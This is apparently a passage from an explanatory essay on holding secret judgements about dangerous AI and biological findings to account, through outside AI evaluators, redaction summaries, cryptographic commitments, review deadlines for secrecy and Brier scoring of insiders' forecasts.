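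Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public about its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR is examining one large training run. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on its approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

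Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two may say less to the next evaluator.

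### Summaries without the dangerous details

A reviewer's report is more useful if readers know what a complete one would contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for AI developers who test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) later compared three developers' reports with the checklist. It notes that several developers already share many details with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes.

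A public report can omit something that a reviewer has seen. A developer could show where this has happened by marking each item on the checklist as published, shown to a named reviewer, or shown to nobody. The questions in a test about weapons may be too dangerous to publish, but the number of questions and the scores of human experts usually aren't. If a developer shows nobody an item that is safe to publish, readers can reasonably ask why.

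The shortest useful summary of withheld material states whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its one sentence on redactions says that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

A biosecurity committee could give more information without describing any methods. To use invented numbers, it might report that it holds 12 withheld findings and considers 3 of them severe, and that independent teams have tested 2 of those 3 and confirmed 1. It might add that its members' estimates of the chance of a resulting catastrophe within ten years range from 0.1% to 2%. A legislator would learn that two of the three severe findings are still unconfirmed and that the members' estimates differ by up to a factor of 20. In 2013, doctors could have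 learned from a similar summary that no outside laboratory had tested the claim that botulinum toxin H was untreatable, without seeing the toxin's genetic sequence.

Even a count of severe findings can reveal too much. If a laboratory cancels a conference talk and the count rises from 3 to 4 a week later, readers can guess where the new finding came from. The committee could reduce this risk by publishing once a year and giving ranges, such as "1 to 5". US technology companies already use ranges to report how many secret government demands for customer data they receive.

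Someone outside the committee should also check its summary. This reviewer can compare the numbers with the files and publish a short statement about whether they match. This takes less time than judging every finding again, but it shows only that the committee has described its opinions accurately.

### Fingerprints of secret documents

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody has rewritten a document since the events it describes. A *cryptographic commitment* makes this possible. It uses a *hash function*, a public formula that turns a document of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its fingerprint or to write a second document that has the same one. The procedure has four steps:

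1. The writer adds a long random number to the secret document.
2. She runs the document and the number through the hash function.
3. She publishes the fingerprint somewhere she can't change it later, such as a newspaper, and keeps everything else secret.
4. When the danger has passed, she releases the document and the random number. Anyone can run them through the same formula and compare the result with the published fingerprint.

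The random number prevents an attacker from guessing the document's contents. Without it, if the document only identified which of 1,000 known germs had a certain weakness, the attacker could compute all 1,000 fingerprints in less than a second and see which one matched. If the writer added a 128-bit random number, the attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ numbers for each germ.

Long before computers, scientists used anagrams to commit to findings without revealing them. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as a jumble of 37 letters, so that he could later prove he was first without telling his rivals what to look for. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a different Latin sentence and thought Galileo had found two moons of Mars. An anagram is a weak commitment because the same letters can fit more than one message. Modern hash functions are designed to make it practically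 impossible to find a second message that fits.

Someone who finds a flaw in software can use a commitment in the same way. She publishes a fingerprint of her report immediately, and the report itself after the maker has fixed the program. Users can then confirm that she knew about the flaw before the fix and work out how long the maker took to fix it.

A matching fingerprint proves that the document existed when the writer published the fingerprint, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the document is true, complete or the writer's own work, or that she believed it. Someone could fake foresight by writing a document for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, publishing all the fingerprints, and later revealing only the document that turned out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many fingerprints the writer has published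 and what happened to the other documents.

Some documents may never be safe to release, but publishing a document's fingerprint can still help a reviewer. If an agency published a fingerprint in 2026 and shows a reviewer the document in 2030, the reviewer can check in private that it is the original and not an edited version. The same method could show which draft a reviewer has read. METR reviewed one version of Anthropic's report from 11 February 2026 and another from 3 March. If the fingerprint of each were published, anyone who later obtained the full text could tell which version they had.

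A laboratory can commit to a withheld document by publishing a fingerprint of it, which takes almost no effort. Once the document is public, anyone can check it against the fingerprint, so nobody has to choose a reviewer. But if the laboratory publishes a fingerprint only when it finds something dangerous, it creates an attention hazard, because people can infer that there is something dangerous to look for. It could avoid this by publishing a fingerprint every month, and committing to a blank page when it has nothing to withhold.

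### Dates for reconsidering secrecy

People who withhold a finding often have no deadline for reconsidering. For example, nobody had a deadline for checking whether existing antitoxins worked against botulinum toxin H.

US law already sets some deadlines for secrecy. A secrecy order on a patent application normally lasts a year unless the government renews it. Under rules dating from 1995, most historically valuable classified records become public after 25 years, but agencies can exempt information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Many dangerous biological findings could qualify for that exemption, so they would need a separate timetable.

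The default when a review date passes without a decision also matters. Suppose a committee holds 100 findings and must reconsider each one every five years, but has time for only 15 of the 20 that come up each year. If overdue findings become public automatically, five come out each year without anyone having checked them. If they stay secret automatically, some may remain hidden long after they have stopped being dangerous. Nobody can take back a publication, so secrecy is the safer default for severe findings. The committee could publish the number of overdue reviews, which would show legislators whether it needs more staff or is avoiding decisions.

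### Scoring past secret judgements

A review date also gives people a chance to check whether the original judgement was right. The WMD Commission could do this for Iraq only because investigators had searched the country after the invasion. Insiders can make such checks easier by writing down forecasts that others can test later. METR complained in its March 2026 review that Anthropic had made few testable predictions about what kinds of long tasks its model could do.

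Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an insider gives each of ten withheld findings an 80% chance of holding up when another laboratory checks it, and five of them do. The score is:

(5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.34

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If the insider had been right to give each of the ten findings an 80% chance of holding up, and the findings were independent, there would have been only about a 3% chance that five or fewer held up. A legislator who learned the score could discount the insider's next warning without knowing what any of the findings were.

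The forecasts have to be about things that people can check safely, without creating a dangerous virus or waiting for a catastrophe. For example, a laboratory can test whether an existing drug works against a toxin, and anyone can see whether another group publishes the same finding within five years. A good score on such questions is only indirect evidence that the insider can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

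Someone other than the forecaster should calculate the score, with access to all the forecasts. If the insider submitted only the five successes in the example, the score would be 0.04. The scorer could tell that five forecasts were missing if a numbered fingerprint of each one had been published when the insider made it.
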